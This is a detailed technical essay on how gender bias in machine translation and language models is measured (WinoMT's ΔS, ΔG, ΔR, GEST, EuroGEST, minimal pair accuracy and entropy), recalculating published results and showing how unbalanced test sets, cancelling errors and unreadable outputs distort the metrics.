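As of early December 2026, the leading AI models appear to have no published translation results on both the pro- and anti-stereotypical sets. The March 2026 study by Manna and colleagues reports results on both, but its newest models are small ones built on Llama 2, which dates from 2023. It is therefore unknown whether the best current systems have a small ΔS and, if so, whether they also have high accuracy.

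Other kinds of tests suggest that recent models still associate words with genders. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) asked ten models to attribute stereotyped phrases to a man or a woman. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 went against the stereotype at a rate of about 0.1 for both masculine and feminine phrases. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so at a rate of 0.31 for feminine phrases and 0.01 for masculine ones, so it leaned towards men. But the models had to guess the gender in this test, and a model that guesses by stereotype may still follow a pronoun when the sentence contains one.

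*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) is more relevant because it tests translation, with a Basque version of WinoMT. Basque has no grammatical gender and its pronouns don't distinguish "he" from "she", so a system has to choose a gender without a cue. The study compared these choices with employment figures from the Basque Country. For translations into Spanish, the correlation was 0.49 for GPT-5 and 0.19 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

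The Basque study treats a higher correlation as a sign of a more faithful translation, and finds that the correlation tends to be higher in models built or tuned for translation. This is defensible when the source leaves the gender open, because employment figures are then a reasonable basis for a guess. In WinoMT, the same sensitivity to occupation would increase ΔS unless the model gave more weight to the pronoun. We therefore can't infer from GPT-5's higher correlation whether its ΔS would be larger than Claude 4 Sonnet's, because the Basque sentences contain no pronoun that specifies the gender.

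## Unequal test sets, cancelling errors and unreadable outputs

A system that translates everyone as masculine has a ΔS of zero on WinoMT because half of the matched sentences are about male-stereotyped occupations and half are about female-stereotyped ones. On a test set with more sentences of one kind, the same system has a gap that looks like stereotyping.

### A false gap of 22 points

SimpleGEN, the set of short sentences that Renduchintala and colleagues wrote for their 2021 study, has this problem. They took occupations from a US Department of Labor list of jobs in high demand, which gave them 11 that were male-stereotyped but only seven that were female-stereotyped. With 74 sentences per occupation, the pro- and anti-stereotypical sets each contain 814 sentences about jobs like mechanic and 518 about jobs like nurse.

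A translator that always chooses the masculine would get the 814 male mechanics right and the 518 female nurses wrong in the pro-stereotypical set, an accuracy of 61.1%. In the anti-stereotypical set, it would get only the 518 male nurses right, an accuracy of 38.9%. Its ΔS would be 22.2, although the occupation has no effect on its output.

Balancing a test set in the usual ways, by gender and by stereotype, doesn't prevent this. SimpleGEN has 1,332 men and 1,332 women, and as many pro- as anti-stereotypical sentences. Kappl reports both kinds of balance for the German test set, but not how many of its sentences are about male-stereotyped occupations, so its gaps may include a false component too.

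If *q* is the share of sentences about male-stereotyped occupations, the definitions give:

ΔS (unbalanced) = ΔS (balanced) + (2*q* − 1) × recall difference

Here the balanced ΔS and the recall difference both give the two kinds of occupation equal weight. In SimpleGEN *q* is 61.1%, so 22.2% of any recall difference ends up in ΔS. The correction for the standard English–Spanish model is small:

| Accuracy (%) | Men | Women |
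|---|---|---|
| Male-stereotyped occupations | 88.2 | 41.7 |
| Female-stereotyped occupations | 48.1 | 69.4 |

The published accuracies are 80.9% and 44.2%, a gap of 36.7 points. With equal weights, the accuracies are 78.8% and 44.9%, and the gap falls to 33.9 points. In German, equal weights reduce the gap more, from 28.0 to 23.9 points, because the model favored men more strongly. Most of the gap remains in both languages after this correction.

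A reader can make this correction only because Renduchintala and colleagues published all four accuracies. They also compared accuracy across occupations within each gender. Accuracy for men was 40.0 points higher in male-stereotyped jobs than in female-stereotyped ones, and accuracy for women was 27.7 points higher in female-stereotyped jobs. The average of these two differences is the balanced ΔS. Both differences would be zero for a translator that always used the masculine, however many sentences each group had.

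The four groups matter for the paper's main question, whether making translation faster makes it more biased. The fastest English–Spanish model combined several shortcuts, such as fewer layers and less precise numbers, and took less than a fifth of the standard model's time. Its published gap was 38.2, compared with 36.7 for the standard model, but its balanced gap was 34.0, almost the same as the standard model's. Accuracy fell by about 11 points for women and 5 for men, and because the test set was unbalanced, this looked like an increase in stereotyping. In German, the balanced gap did grow, by almost 9 points.

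*Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender* (Renduchintala and Williams, 2021) avoids this problem with a related test that uses 19 occupations of each kind. It covers translation from English into 20 languages. The models were still more accurate when the person fitted the stereotype, and more accurate for men than for women in every language. Accuracy also fell more for women than for men when the person went against the stereotype, the reverse of the SimpleGEN result for Spanish. ΔS averages the two losses, so it can't show which is larger.

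### How Flan-T5's errors cancelled

Even on balanced sets, a small ΔS can hide a large difference between men and women without a strong masculine default. Flan-T5's ΔS of −0.2 in German, from the 2023 study by Attanasio and colleagues, comes from these accuracies:

| Accuracy (%) | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-stereotypical set | 80.2 | 64.7 | 72.4 |
| Anti-stereotypical set | 77.1 | 68.1 | 72.6 |
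| Average | 78.6 | 66.4 | 72.5 |

Accuracy differs by 0.2 points between the pro- and anti-stereotypical sets but by about 12 points between men and women, a gap that cancels out of ΔS. The small effects of the stereotype also cancel, because accuracy was about 3 points higher for men when they fitted it and about 3 points lower for women when they did.

Flan-T5's ΔG was also small, at 2.7, even though the model failed on 34 in 100 women and 21 in 100 men. The two gaps alone can therefore make its treatment of men and women look more equal than it was.

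Attanasio and colleagues suggest that low accuracy might have made this ΔS artificially small. They noticed the problem when they tried to improve the model by putting four translated examples in its prompt. They chose examples from sentences in which the pronoun had contributed least to the choice of noun. German accuracy rose from 67.5% to 69.8%, but ΔS moved from −1.2 to −10.4. (These figures come from the paper's appendix, where the original ΔS is −1.2 instead of −0.2.)

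Their control experiment counts against that explanation. With four randomly chosen examples, accuracy was 67.4%, practically the same as without examples, but ΔS was 24.4. Low accuracy alone therefore doesn't produce a small ΔS. Saunders and Byrne's explanation for their Spanish system also requires a strong masculine default, but Flan-T5 had only a mild one in German.

Errors can also cancel between occupations. In Spanish, the chosen examples reduced Flan-T5's overall ΔG from 7.2 to 2.1, but the gap for farmers grew from 38 to 70 points.

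### Published gaps that don't match the accuracies

The other ΔS values in the Flan-T5 and mT0 study need a warning. The last two columns here are recalculated from the paper's accuracies for men and women in each set, counting every error as a noun of the wrong gender:

| Model and target language | ΔS, main results | ΔS, appendix | Difference in accuracy | Difference in feminine F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
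| Flan-T5, Spanish | 35.1 | 34.3 | 25.9 | 34.7 |
| Flan-T5, German | −0.2 | −1.2 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| mT0, Spanish | 42.7 | 33.8 | 16.7 | 33.1 |
| mT0, German | 25.6 | 21.1 | 11.5 | 21.0 |

Attanasio and colleagues write in their code instructions that they used WinoMT's original program, which calculates ΔS from accuracy. But only Flan-T5's German result in the main table fits that definition. The appendix values are all within a point of the difference in feminine F1, so a script may have compared only the feminine F1 scores. The main results for mT0, 42.7 and 25.6, match neither calculation.

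The accuracies don't seem to come from a smaller sample of sentences. All eight percentages for the pro-stereotypical set correspond to whole numbers of correct translations out of 792, half of the set's 1,584 sentences.

The choice of formula can reverse a comparison. Google Translate had a Spanish ΔS of 21.3 in the 2019 study. mT0 looks twice as stereotyped as Google Translate if its gap is 42.7, but less stereotyped if its gap is 16.7, the value its accuracies imply. When a paper gives accuracies for all four groups, it is worth recalculating ΔS before comparing it with other results.

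### Outputs without a readable gender

All these measures also depend on how researchers treat unknown outputs. At WMT 2020, Kocmi and colleagues found that such outputs made up 1–2% of translations into Czech, German and Polish but about 13% of those into Russian. In the March 2026 study by Manna and colleagues, the rates for Italian were 9.4% for Llama 2, 10.3% for TowerBase and 12.8% for TowerInstruct, a version of TowerBase trained to follow translation instructions.

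Such differences can distort comparisons between languages. M2M-100, one of the models that Renduchintala and Williams tested, got the gender right in 61% of sentences in Spanish and 60% in Russian. But 17% of its Spanish outputs had no readable gender, compared with 2% of its Russian ones. Among the readable outputs, it was right 74% of the time in Spanish and 61% in Russian.

Kocmi and colleagues considered excluding unknown outputs, but that would give each system a different test set. Counting them as errors, as WinoMT does, penalises systems for faults in the scoring program. They kept the WinoMT rule and argued that it shouldn't skew the results, since unknown outputs were about equally common for men and women (12.9% and 13.5% in Russian).

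That argument works better for ΔG than for ΔS. The pro- and anti-stereotypical sets each contain both genders, so the rates could be equal for men and women but differ between the sets. Suppose a system gets the gender right in 70% of readable outputs in both sets, but more outputs are unreadable in the anti-stereotypical set:

| | Pro-stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 1,000 | 1,000 |
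| Unknown outputs | 50 | 150 |
| Right gender | 665 | 595 |
| Wrong gender | 285 | 255 |
| Accuracy, unknown outputs as errors | 66.5% | 59.5% |
| Accuracy, unknown outputs left out | 70.0% | 70.0% |

ΔS is 7 points under the usual rule and zero if the unknown outputs are left out. Equal rates of unknown outputs in the two sets would also shrink ΔS if they removed right and wrong answers in proportion. With 13% unknown in each set, a true gap of 30 points would fall to about 26.

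Unequal rates could arise if the program failed to recognise rare feminine nouns. Women in male-stereotyped occupations appear only in the anti-stereotypical set, where they make up half of the people. If the program couldn't read the correct noun for a fifth of them, even a perfectly faithful translator would have a ΔS of 10.

Leaving out unreadable outputs doesn't fully correct this. If a system translates 50 of 100 female mechanics correctly, but the program can't read 20 of those 50 nouns, the true accuracy is 50%. Counting the unreadable nouns as errors gives 30%. Leaving them out gives 37.5%, which is still too low because every omitted translation was correct.

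If a paper reports only an overall rate of unknown outputs, readers can still work out how much those outputs could change the gap. TowerInstruct's ΔS was 26.2. If 12.8% of the outputs in each set were unknown, the true value could be anywhere from 13.4 to 39.0, depending on which of them were right. Readers can conclude from this range that the model relied on stereotypes, but they can't rank it against Llama 2 and TowerBase, whose gaps were 24.7 and 28.6.

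Manna and colleagues made a similar check for accuracy and found that counting every unknown output as correct didn't change their main conclusions. Doing so would widen TowerInstruct's lead over the other two models, because they had fewer unknown outputs.

In other studies, the treatment of unknown outputs matters more. In Kappl's test from German into Italian, SYSTRAN's accuracy was 70.9% and DeepL's was 61.9%. Excluding unknown outputs, they were 82.2% and 81.2%. Kappl suspects that the word aligner struggled with complex German sentences. Unknown outputs may also have contributed to GPT-4o-mini's ΔS of −15.5 in Russian, a difference of about 19 sentences. About one in six of its Russian outputs had no readable gender, but the paper doesn't give the rate for each set.

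### Bad translations and incomplete word lists

Many unknown outputs are bad translations, and counting those as errors seems reasonable. For example, a Czech system may translate "hairdresser" as "hair salon". The system with the lowest BLEU score in Czech, zlabs-nlp, had 248 unknown outputs, compared with an average of 90.

But whether a bad translation counts as unknown can depend on luck. Renduchintala and Williams show a Spanish sentence in which "my sister" is *carpenteria*, a misspelling of the word for carpentry. Their program found a feminine noun and marked the translation correct. In another sentence, an engineer became *la ingeniería* ("engineering"), and the program marked the translation inconclusive.

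Replacing the grammatical analysis with a word list causes other problems. SimpleGEN's scoring uses a list of accepted translations. The version printed in the paper swaps the Spanish plurals for "mechanics", giving *mecánicas* as masculine and *mecánicos* as feminine. If the program used the list as printed, it would count masculine nouns as correct for groups of female mechanics. The list also accepts only *Krankenschwester* for a female nurse in German, although *Krankenpflegerin* is equally correct.

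The number of translations accepted for each occupation greatly affects how many outputs can be checked for gender. Attanasio and colleagues used a list with one masculine and one feminine noun per occupation to locate nouns for their analysis of pronouns. They found the occupation in only 39% of Flan-T5's German translations, because the model often used synonyms, left words in English or mistranslated them. Kocmi and colleagues compiled fuller lists for Czech and could identify the gender in all but 284 of 46,656 outputs.

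### Occupations with no common feminine form

Even when the program correctly identifies a noun as masculine, the system may not be the only reason for the masculine form. Polish speakers rarely use a feminine form of *mechanik* (mechanic), so a system's training data will contain few examples. Kocmi and colleagues quote a translation of a sentence in which a librarian waves at a mechanic and walks away from "her". The Polish keeps the pronoun feminine (*niej*) but uses the masculine *mechanika*, and the test counts this as an error.

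Adding *pani* ("Mrs") would have avoided the error. One system did this for a female veterinarian, writing *pani weterynarz poinformowała*. The verb *poinformowała* ("informed") also has a feminine ending. Without *pani*, a Polish reader would still know from the verb that the vet is a woman, but a test that checks only the noun would probably miss it.

Stanovsky and colleagues noted in 2019 that occupations with only one gendered form tend to be those stereotypically associated with that gender. Unlike a general masculine default, a missing feminine form for "mechanic" affects only that male-stereotyped occupation, so it increases ΔS. A missing masculine form for a female-stereotyped occupation also increases ΔS. For example, a housekeeper is *la governante* in Italian even when he is a man. Part of a positive ΔS may therefore come from the target language's vocabulary, so comparing ΔS between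 languages is risky even for the same system.

Removing these occupations can unbalance the test. Kocmi and colleagues left out "mover", a male-stereotyped occupation, because it has no feminine counterpart in Czech and no Polish translation. That leaves 19 male-stereotyped and 20 female-stereotyped occupations. If each has the same number of sentences, an always-masculine translator would have a ΔS of about −2.6. In Polish, zlabs-nlp made nearly everyone masculine, and restoring the balance would raise its ΔS from 4.3 to about 6.

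Some words, such as the Czech *vedoucí* (supervisor), have a single form for both genders. Kocmi and colleagues always count *vedoucí* as correct. Treating it as unknown would lower accuracy by two or three points but leave ΔS almost unchanged, since the word appears equally often in both sets.

Researchers could give the same sentences to professional translators to see how much of the problem comes from the systems and how much from the language. If Polish translators marked a female mechanic as a woman in most sentences, by whatever means, the language could hardly explain why the systems at WMT 2020 almost never did.

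## Measuring the masculine default directly

A masculine default cancels out of ΔS, so it needs a measure of its own. The simplest is the one Saunders and Byrne used, the male:female ratio:

male:female ratio = masculine outputs ÷ feminine outputs

A ratio of *r* corresponds to a masculine rate of *r* ÷ (1 + *r*), so the 6.3 of their Spanish baseline means 86%. The ratio is undefined when every output is masculine, because the divisor is zero, and it is unstable close to that point. A system with one feminine noun in 3,888 WinoMT translations would have a ratio of 3,887, and a second feminine noun would halve it. The masculine rate contains the same information and would barely change.

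Even a very good system can have a ratio slightly above 1. On WinoMT, a system that got the gender of every man and woman right and made all 240 "they" sentences masculine would have a ratio of 1.13. A ratio near 1 doesn't prove accuracy, since choosing genders at random or following the stereotype also produces about as many masculine nouns as feminine ones.

### ΔG and ΔR

ΔG, the masculine F1 minus the feminine F1, does use the cues, but a translator that always chose the masculine would score 63.8 on the full WinoMT set, not 100. Its masculine recall would be 100% and its masculine precision only 46.9%, which gives a masculine F1 of 63.8, and its feminine F1 would be zero. Without the "they" sentences, its ΔG would be about 66.7. SYSTRAN's Arabic ΔG in the 2019 study was 49.4, more than three-quarters of the 63.8 that a complete masculine default would produce.

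ΔR, the recall difference, has a more natural scale, on which always-masculine output scores 100 if the program can read every noun. The first three measures in this table come from the ordinary systems that Choubey and colleagues trained as baselines. They describe their ΔS as a difference in F1:

| English into | Gender accuracy (%) | ΔG | ΔR | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 75.5 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 4.1 |
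| French | 66.2 | −0.2 | 13.3 | 16.9 |
| Hebrew | 47.5 | 13.8 | 30.9 | 27.0 |
| Italian | 38.8 | 31.5 | 50.9 | 13.9 |
| Russian | 34.1 | 32.7 | 46.6 | 1.5 |

Russian is the least biased of the five by ΔS, although its ΔR is the second largest. In French, ΔG very slightly favors women, but recall is 13 points higher for men.

Training experiments in the same paper suggest that ΔR tracks the masculine default. Choubey and colleagues had the baseline models translate English sentences about people of one gender, kept the translations that preserved that gender, and added them to the training text. In all five languages, ΔR fell when they added only sentences about women and rose when they added only sentences about men. In Italian, it fell from 50.9 to 24.6 with the sentences about women and rose to 65.0 with those about men.

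However, ΔR doesn't solve the problem that Choubey and colleagues used to introduce it. It gives their two imaginary models the same score, although one makes every "they" masculine and the other only half. Telling them apart requires measuring their masculine rate on sentences that leave the gender open.

### GEST: two rates for sentences without a cue

GEST, the dataset introduced in *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders*, consists of 3,565 such sentences, all in the first person. "I am emotional" has to become *Som emotívny* in Slovak if the speaker is a man and *Som emotívna* if the speaker is a woman, but the English doesn't indicate the speaker's gender.

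Professional translators wrote the sentences to illustrate 16 stereotypes, seven about women and nine about men. "I like when my hair shines" belongs to the stereotype that women are beautiful, and "I am the manager of this company" to the one that men are leaders. For each stereotype, the researchers calculated the masculine rate of the translations. With *p*_f as the average rate for the female stereotypes and *p*_m as the average for the male ones, they defined:

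stereotype rate: *f*_s = *p*_m − *p*_f

global masculine rate: *f*_m = (*p*_m + *p*_f)/2

The stereotype rate, like ΔS, is a difference between two masculine rates. Having nine male stereotypes and only seven female ones doesn't distort it, because each group has its own average. Always-masculine output has an *f*_s of 0 and an *f*_m of 1, so the default shows up only in *f*_m.

The researchers call the two kinds of behavior "mutually exclusive", since a system that always uses the masculine can't be choosing genders by stereotype. This is strictly true only when every translation is masculine. The limit on ΔS applies here too, so *f*_s can't exceed 2 × (1 − *f*_m) when most translations are masculine. At an *f*_m of 0.9, a system can have an *f*_s of up to 0.2.

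Most real systems showed both. The study covered Amazon Translate, DeepL, Google Translate and NLLB-200 in up to nine Slavic languages, 32 combinations in all. On average, 86% of the translations for male stereotypes were masculine, and so were 70% of those for female stereotypes. That gives an *f*_s of 0.16 and an *f*_m of 0.78. The rates published for each stereotype allow the same calculation for single systems:

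| System and target language | Masculine, female stereotypes (%) | Masculine, male stereotypes (%) | *f*_s | *f*_m | Largest possible *f*_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Serbian | 93 | 97 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Google, Czech | 85 | 95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Google, Polish | 57 | 82 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| NLLB-200, Russian | 52 | 78 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Amazon, Russian | 33 | 53 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

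Amazon's *f*_s is five times as high in Russian as in Serbian. Amazon produced few feminine translations in Serbian, but 68% of them were for female stereotypes, compared with 59% in Russian, if both types of stereotype count equally. The researchers therefore advise comparing *f*_s mainly between systems with a similar *f*_m. In Czech, DeepL and NLLB-200 had similar enough *f*_m values for the researchers to conclude that DeepL's translations were more stereotyped.

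The pattern across stereotypes was very regular. Sentences about beauty were the most feminine of the 16 groups in 31 of the 32 combinations. One exception was the stereotype that men are sexual, whose sentences came out more feminine than those for the other male stereotypes. The researchers suspect that the systems had learned to associate sex with women instead.

Some of *f*_s may come from single words rather than the meaning of the sentence. The researchers picked out 166 sentences that illustrate male stereotypes but mention children, partners or family. These sentences had a masculine rate of 78%, halfway between the averages for the male and female stereotypes.

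GEST also doesn't reward translations that avoid gender. An average of about 550 sentences per combination were excluded because the program found no gender in the translation, and in a manual check most such translations were neutral. No GEST sentence has a right answer, so a high *f*_m doesn't show whether the system would use feminine forms if the source contained "she".

### EuroGEST: the same stereotypes in language models

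Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *EuroGEST*, extended the dataset to 30 European languages and used it on 24 language models. They scored the probability of sentences and did not ask for translations. Each model received a masculine and a feminine version of the same sentence, differing in a word ending or in an added "he said" or "she said". The score is:

masculine score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(ℓ_f − ℓ_m))

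Here ℓ_m and ℓ_f are the average log-probabilities per token (a word or piece of a word) of the two versions. A score of 0.5 means that the model favors neither. (The formula printed in the paper has the two the other way round, which contradicts its description of the results.)

All the models had higher masculine scores for male stereotypes than for female ones. The difference grew with model size in every family tested, and training models to follow instructions didn't reliably reduce it. This fits Kocmi and colleagues' suspicion that better systems learn stronger stereotypes, although a model with a strong stereotypical association can still translate using the gender a pronoun indicates.

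Rowe and colleagues warn against interpreting the masculine scores alone. Masculine forms are more common in training text and often take fewer tokens, which raises their probability regardless of any stereotype. They therefore estimated each model's default in each language by averaging over seven female and seven male stereotypes, and measured how far each stereotype departed from it.

Their overall stereotype score divides the average masculine score for male stereotypes by the average for female ones. A system that always chose the masculine would score 1, the same as a system with no stereotyping. A weaker masculine default also pulls the ratio toward 1. Suppose a male stereotype multiplies the odds of the masculine by 1.5 and a female stereotype divides them by 1.5. If the odds are otherwise even, the two scores are 0.6 and 0.4, and their ratio is 1.5. If the odds otherwise favor the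 masculine nine to one, the scores are 0.93 and 0.86, and the ratio is only 1.09. The score that the GEST researchers used for language models avoids this problem by comparing the odds.

### Is the system undecided when it should be?

Probabilities can also show how strongly a translation system favors the form it outputs. It may have assigned the same masculine noun a probability of 55% or 95%.

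*Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2026) turns this into a test with two conditions. When the source makes the gender clear, the system should assign a higher probability to a translation with the right gender than to one with the wrong gender. When the source leaves the gender open, as with "they", the system should be less certain than when the source contains "he" or "she".

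They measured uncertainty by entropy. Their preferred version is low when 128 sampled translations of a sentence resemble each other and high when they vary. The second condition then becomes:

ΔH = (entropy with "he" or "she" − entropy with "they") ÷ average of the two

A negative ΔH meets the condition. If a system always uses masculine nouns and the rest of its wording varies equally in both cases, ΔH is zero.

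| System | Spanish | French | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 0.09 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| M2M100 | 0.19 | 0.14 | −0.11 | −0.25 |
| Tower+ | −0.15 | −0.74 | −0.73 | −0.48 |

Only Tower+ met the condition in every language. OPUS-MT failed it in Spanish, where its gender accuracy was 68%, but met it in Ukrainian, where its accuracy was 45%. The ability to choose the right gender when there is a cue is evidently separate from the ability to stay undecided without one.

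In the sentence about a mechanic who had completed a repair, OPUS-MT used a feminine noun in 72 of 128 Ukrainian translations with "she" and in none with "they". The model therefore leaned strongly towards the masculine, and the pronoun only just overcame it. (The sampling excluded any token with a probability below 20%, so zero feminine translations needn't mean zero probability.)

But this entropy also rises with changes of wording that have nothing to do with gender. In Russian, OPUS-MT made the mechanic masculine in every sample, whatever the pronoun. The entropies were 0.33 for "he", 0.00 for "she" and 0.37 for "they", which gives a ΔH of about −0.77. By the formula, the model was appropriately uncertain about "they", although none of its translations made the mechanic female.

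Entropy doesn't show the direction of a preference either. A 95% preference for the masculine has the same entropy as a 95% preference for the feminine. After a debiasing treatment, OPUS-MT made the Ukrainian word for "mechanic" feminine in all 128 translations with "she", but also in all 128 with "they". Staliūnaitė and colleagues point out that their measure correctly doesn't count this as an improvement, but a reader needs the counts to see that the preference changed from masculine to feminine.

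This may be why Tower+ does so well here, although Manna and colleagues found that it translated about nine in ten people as masculine when the pronoun was neutral. Its translations of "they" sentences could vary more in wording, or feminine nouns could be more common in the samples than in the single translations that Manna and colleagues scored.

### Ambiguous people in 2026

*ConGA* uses transcribed speech instead of invented sentences about occupations. A linguist marked each reference to a person in the English as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, then marked the words that show gender in Italian translations by TowerInstruct and mBART.

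| | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous person made masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Ambiguous person made feminine | 35 | 29 |
| Woman made masculine | 8 | 25 |
| Woman kept feminine | 104 | 88 |
| Man made feminine | 0 | 2 |
| Man kept masculine | 173 | 165 |

TowerInstruct made ambiguous people masculine 86% of the time and mBART 88%. Their error rates on women differed much more. When the English identified a woman and the Italian showed a gender, TowerInstruct got the gender wrong 7% of the time and mBART 22%. The masculine rate for ambiguous people is therefore not a substitute for an error rate on women.

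The models weren't always consistent even about one person's gender. In "you're still dry, you're just being nice", TowerInstruct made the listener feminine with *asciutta* ("dry") and then masculine with *bravo* ("nice").

The ideal value for these rates is less obvious. Staliūnaitė and colleagues treat an even split as ideal when the gender is unspecified. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* instead compares translations from Basque with employment figures, using a score called GRAPE. The masculine version of the score is the masculine share of the translations divided by the share of men in the job, minus 1. A score of 0 means the two shares match, and a score of 1 means the masculine share is twice the share of men.

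Women are 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country, so always translating the word as masculine would give a GRAPE score of 27.6. The systems tested averaged 23.4 in Spanish. In a job where half the workers are women, always-masculine output would score only 1, so an average of GRAPE scores reflects a few female-dominated jobs more than the general default.

### When the masculine is generic

One could object that the right masculine rate for people whose gender is ambiguous is close to 100%, because Spanish, French and Italian grammar uses the masculine for people of unknown or mixed gender. Human writing gives this some support. In the Basque study's other dataset, 60% of the Spanish sentences with gendered references to people contained a masculine of this kind, such as *los investigadores* for researchers in general. A system trained on such text will reproduce the convention, and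 readers may find the result normal.

*ConGA* answers the objection by separating errors from bias. Using a masculine form for a woman is an error, while using one for a person whose gender is ambiguous is acceptable in any single sentence. Across all the ambiguous cases, though, 215 masculine forms against 35 feminine ones show a preference. This division seems sensible, but the paper's precision scores don't follow it, since they count every masculine form in an ambiguous case against the system.

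The objection is weaker for GEST, because most of its translations show gender in verbs and adjectives that agree with the speaker. A Russian woman who cried would say *plakala*, not the masculine *plakal*, so using the masculine form means guessing the speaker's gender. With job titles, however, a Slovak woman may call herself *vedec* ("scientist") although the feminine *vedkyňa* exists, and the GEST researchers note that usage varies with dialect and even politics.

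It is weaker still for WinoMT's "he" and "she" sentences, where the source specifies the gender and *el doctor* is wrong for a woman. The same test is less fair in Russian. *Vrach* ("doctor") is masculine, but Russians also use it for women, sometimes with a feminine verb, because the feminine *vrachikha* is rude. A program that checks only the noun counts this as a mistake. It can make the opposite error in Italian, where *la guardia* is feminine but can refer to a male guard.

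Human judgments suggest that the problem in Russian is large. Choubey and colleagues asked fluent speakers to judge the gender in 100 translations from their baselines, half of them about women. The speakers accepted 79% of the German translations (the program's figure was 75.5%), 50% of the Italian (38.8%) and 80% of the Russian (34.1%). The paper doesn't explain the Russian difference, which probably includes nouns the program couldn't analyze as well as masculine nouns that sound right for a woman. Even if all 20 Russian errors concerned women, the recall difference in that sample would be only 40 points. The published Russian ΔR of 46.6 therefore probably overstates how often a Russian reader would be misled.

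## Testing whether changing the pronoun changes the translation

The masculine rate, ΔR and ΔS are averages over many sentences, so none of them directly shows whether a system would have used a different noun if the pronoun had been different. Testing this requires giving the system both versions of a sentence and scoring the two translations together.

### Scoring two sentences at once

Manna and colleagues proposed minimal pair accuracy (MPA) for this purpose in 2025:

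MPA = pairs with the right gender in both translations ÷ all pairs

In one of their pairs, an analyst consults a librarian because "she" or "he" knows a lot about books. NLLB-200 translated the two versions like this:

*L'analista ha consultato la bibliotecaria perché sa molto di libri.*

*L'analista ha consultato il bibliotecario perché sa molto di libri.*

Italian doesn't need a pronoun before *sa* ("knows"), so only the article and the noun show the librarian's gender. Both translations are right, so the pair counts toward MPA. If NLLB-200 had written *la bibliotecaria* both times, it would have scored 50% in gender accuracy but 0% in MPA.

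A translator that always matches the noun's gender to the pronoun has an MPA of 100%. One that makes every noun masculine scores 0%, and so does one that always follows the stereotype, because neither changes the noun's gender when the pronoun changes. Choosing the gender at random with equal odds gives an expected score of 25%, since both sentences in a pair have to be right. Uneven odds lower the score. If a share *p* of the nouns are masculine, the expected MPA is *p*(1 − *p*), or about 13% when 85% are masculine.

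*MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022) scored sentences in pairs before the method had a name. Annotators took sentences about people from Wikipedia and wrote a second version of each with every gendered word changed, so that a girl taught by "dour nuns" became a boy taught by "dour monks". A pair counts as correct only if both translations are right, so random guessing scores low. The ordinary systems in the study got 71.0% of the pairs right in German, 63.0% in French and 79.7% in Russian. Adding training data made by Choubey and colleagues' method raised the score to 72.0% in French and 87.0% in Russian, but left it almost unchanged in German.

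These scores are much higher than most of the WinoMT results below, partly because the scoring is more lenient. A translation fails only if it contains a word that is in the wrong-gender reference translation but not in the correct-gender one. It therefore passes if it avoids gender or uses a wrong form that neither reference contains.

### ΔS and MPA for the same six systems

Manna and colleagues tested OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART on WinoMT in 2025, translating from English into Italian. In March 2026, Manna and colleagues gave the same test to Llama 2, TowerBase and TowerInstruct. Subtracting the published accuracies gives ΔS for all six:

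| System, English–Italian | Pro-stereotypical accuracy (%) | Anti-stereotypical accuracy (%) | ΔS | MPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 55.7 | 34.2 | 21.5 | 6.1 |
| mBART | 76.6 | 54.0 | 22.6 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2 | 64.8 | 40.1 | 24.7 | 13.1 |
| TowerInstruct | 75.9 | 49.7 | 26.2 | 36.7 |
| NLLB-200 | 74.9 | 47.3 | 27.6 | 30.2 |
| TowerBase | 65.2 | 36.6 | 28.6 | 12.3 |

OPUS-MT has the smallest ΔS, and its translations follow the pronoun least. mBART's ΔS is nearly the same, and the difference could be due to chance, but mBART got six times as many pairs right. Across the six systems, the correlation between ΔS and MPA is only about 0.1.

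Plain gender accuracy does much better, ranking the six systems in the same order as MPA. But it can overstate how often a system uses the pronoun correctly. Llama 2's accuracy averages 52.5% over the two sets, even though it adjusted the noun correctly in only 13.1% of the pairs.

ΔS is sometimes more informative. Among the speech translation systems Papi and colleagues studied, those with a smaller ΔS tended to have a smaller gap in F1 between men and women (a correlation of 0.54).

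MPA doesn't show how the remaining pairs failed, but a reader who also has the two accuracies can work it out. Subtracting MPA from the pro-stereotypical accuracy gives the share of pairs in which only the pro-stereotypical sentence was right, and the same works for the anti-stereotypical one:

| Share of pairs (%) | Both right | Only pro-stereotypical right | Only anti-stereotypical right | Neither right |
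|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 6.1 | 49.6 | 28.1 | 16.2 |
| mBART | 38.5 | 38.1 | 15.5 | 7.9 |
| Llama 2 | 13.1 | 51.7 | 27.0 | 8.2 |
| TowerInstruct | 36.7 | 39.2 | 13.0 | 11.1 |

ΔS is the second column minus the third. mBART is about 12 points lower than OPUS-MT in both columns, so the two models have nearly the same ΔS. Unknown outputs probably make up most of the last column, since its values for Llama 2 and TowerInstruct are close to those models' rates of unknown outputs.

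### What Llama 2 did with "she"

In male-stereotyped occupations, Llama 2 translated the gender correctly in 90.2% of sentences with "he" and 9.9% of sentences with "she". Since 90.2% of the translations with "he" were masculine, at most 9.8% were feminine. Replacing "he" with "she" raised the feminine share to 9.9% and left the gender of most translations unchanged.

Manna and colleagues also report that only 26.6% of the pairs Llama 2 got right were about male-stereotyped occupations. If half of all the pairs are of that type, the outcomes for each type were roughly:

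| Llama 2, share of pairs (%) | Male-stereotyped occupations | Female-stereotyped occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 7.0 | 19.2 |
| Only "he" right | 83.2 | 51.0 |
| Only "she" right | 2.9 | 20.3 |
| Neither right | 6.9 | 9.5 |

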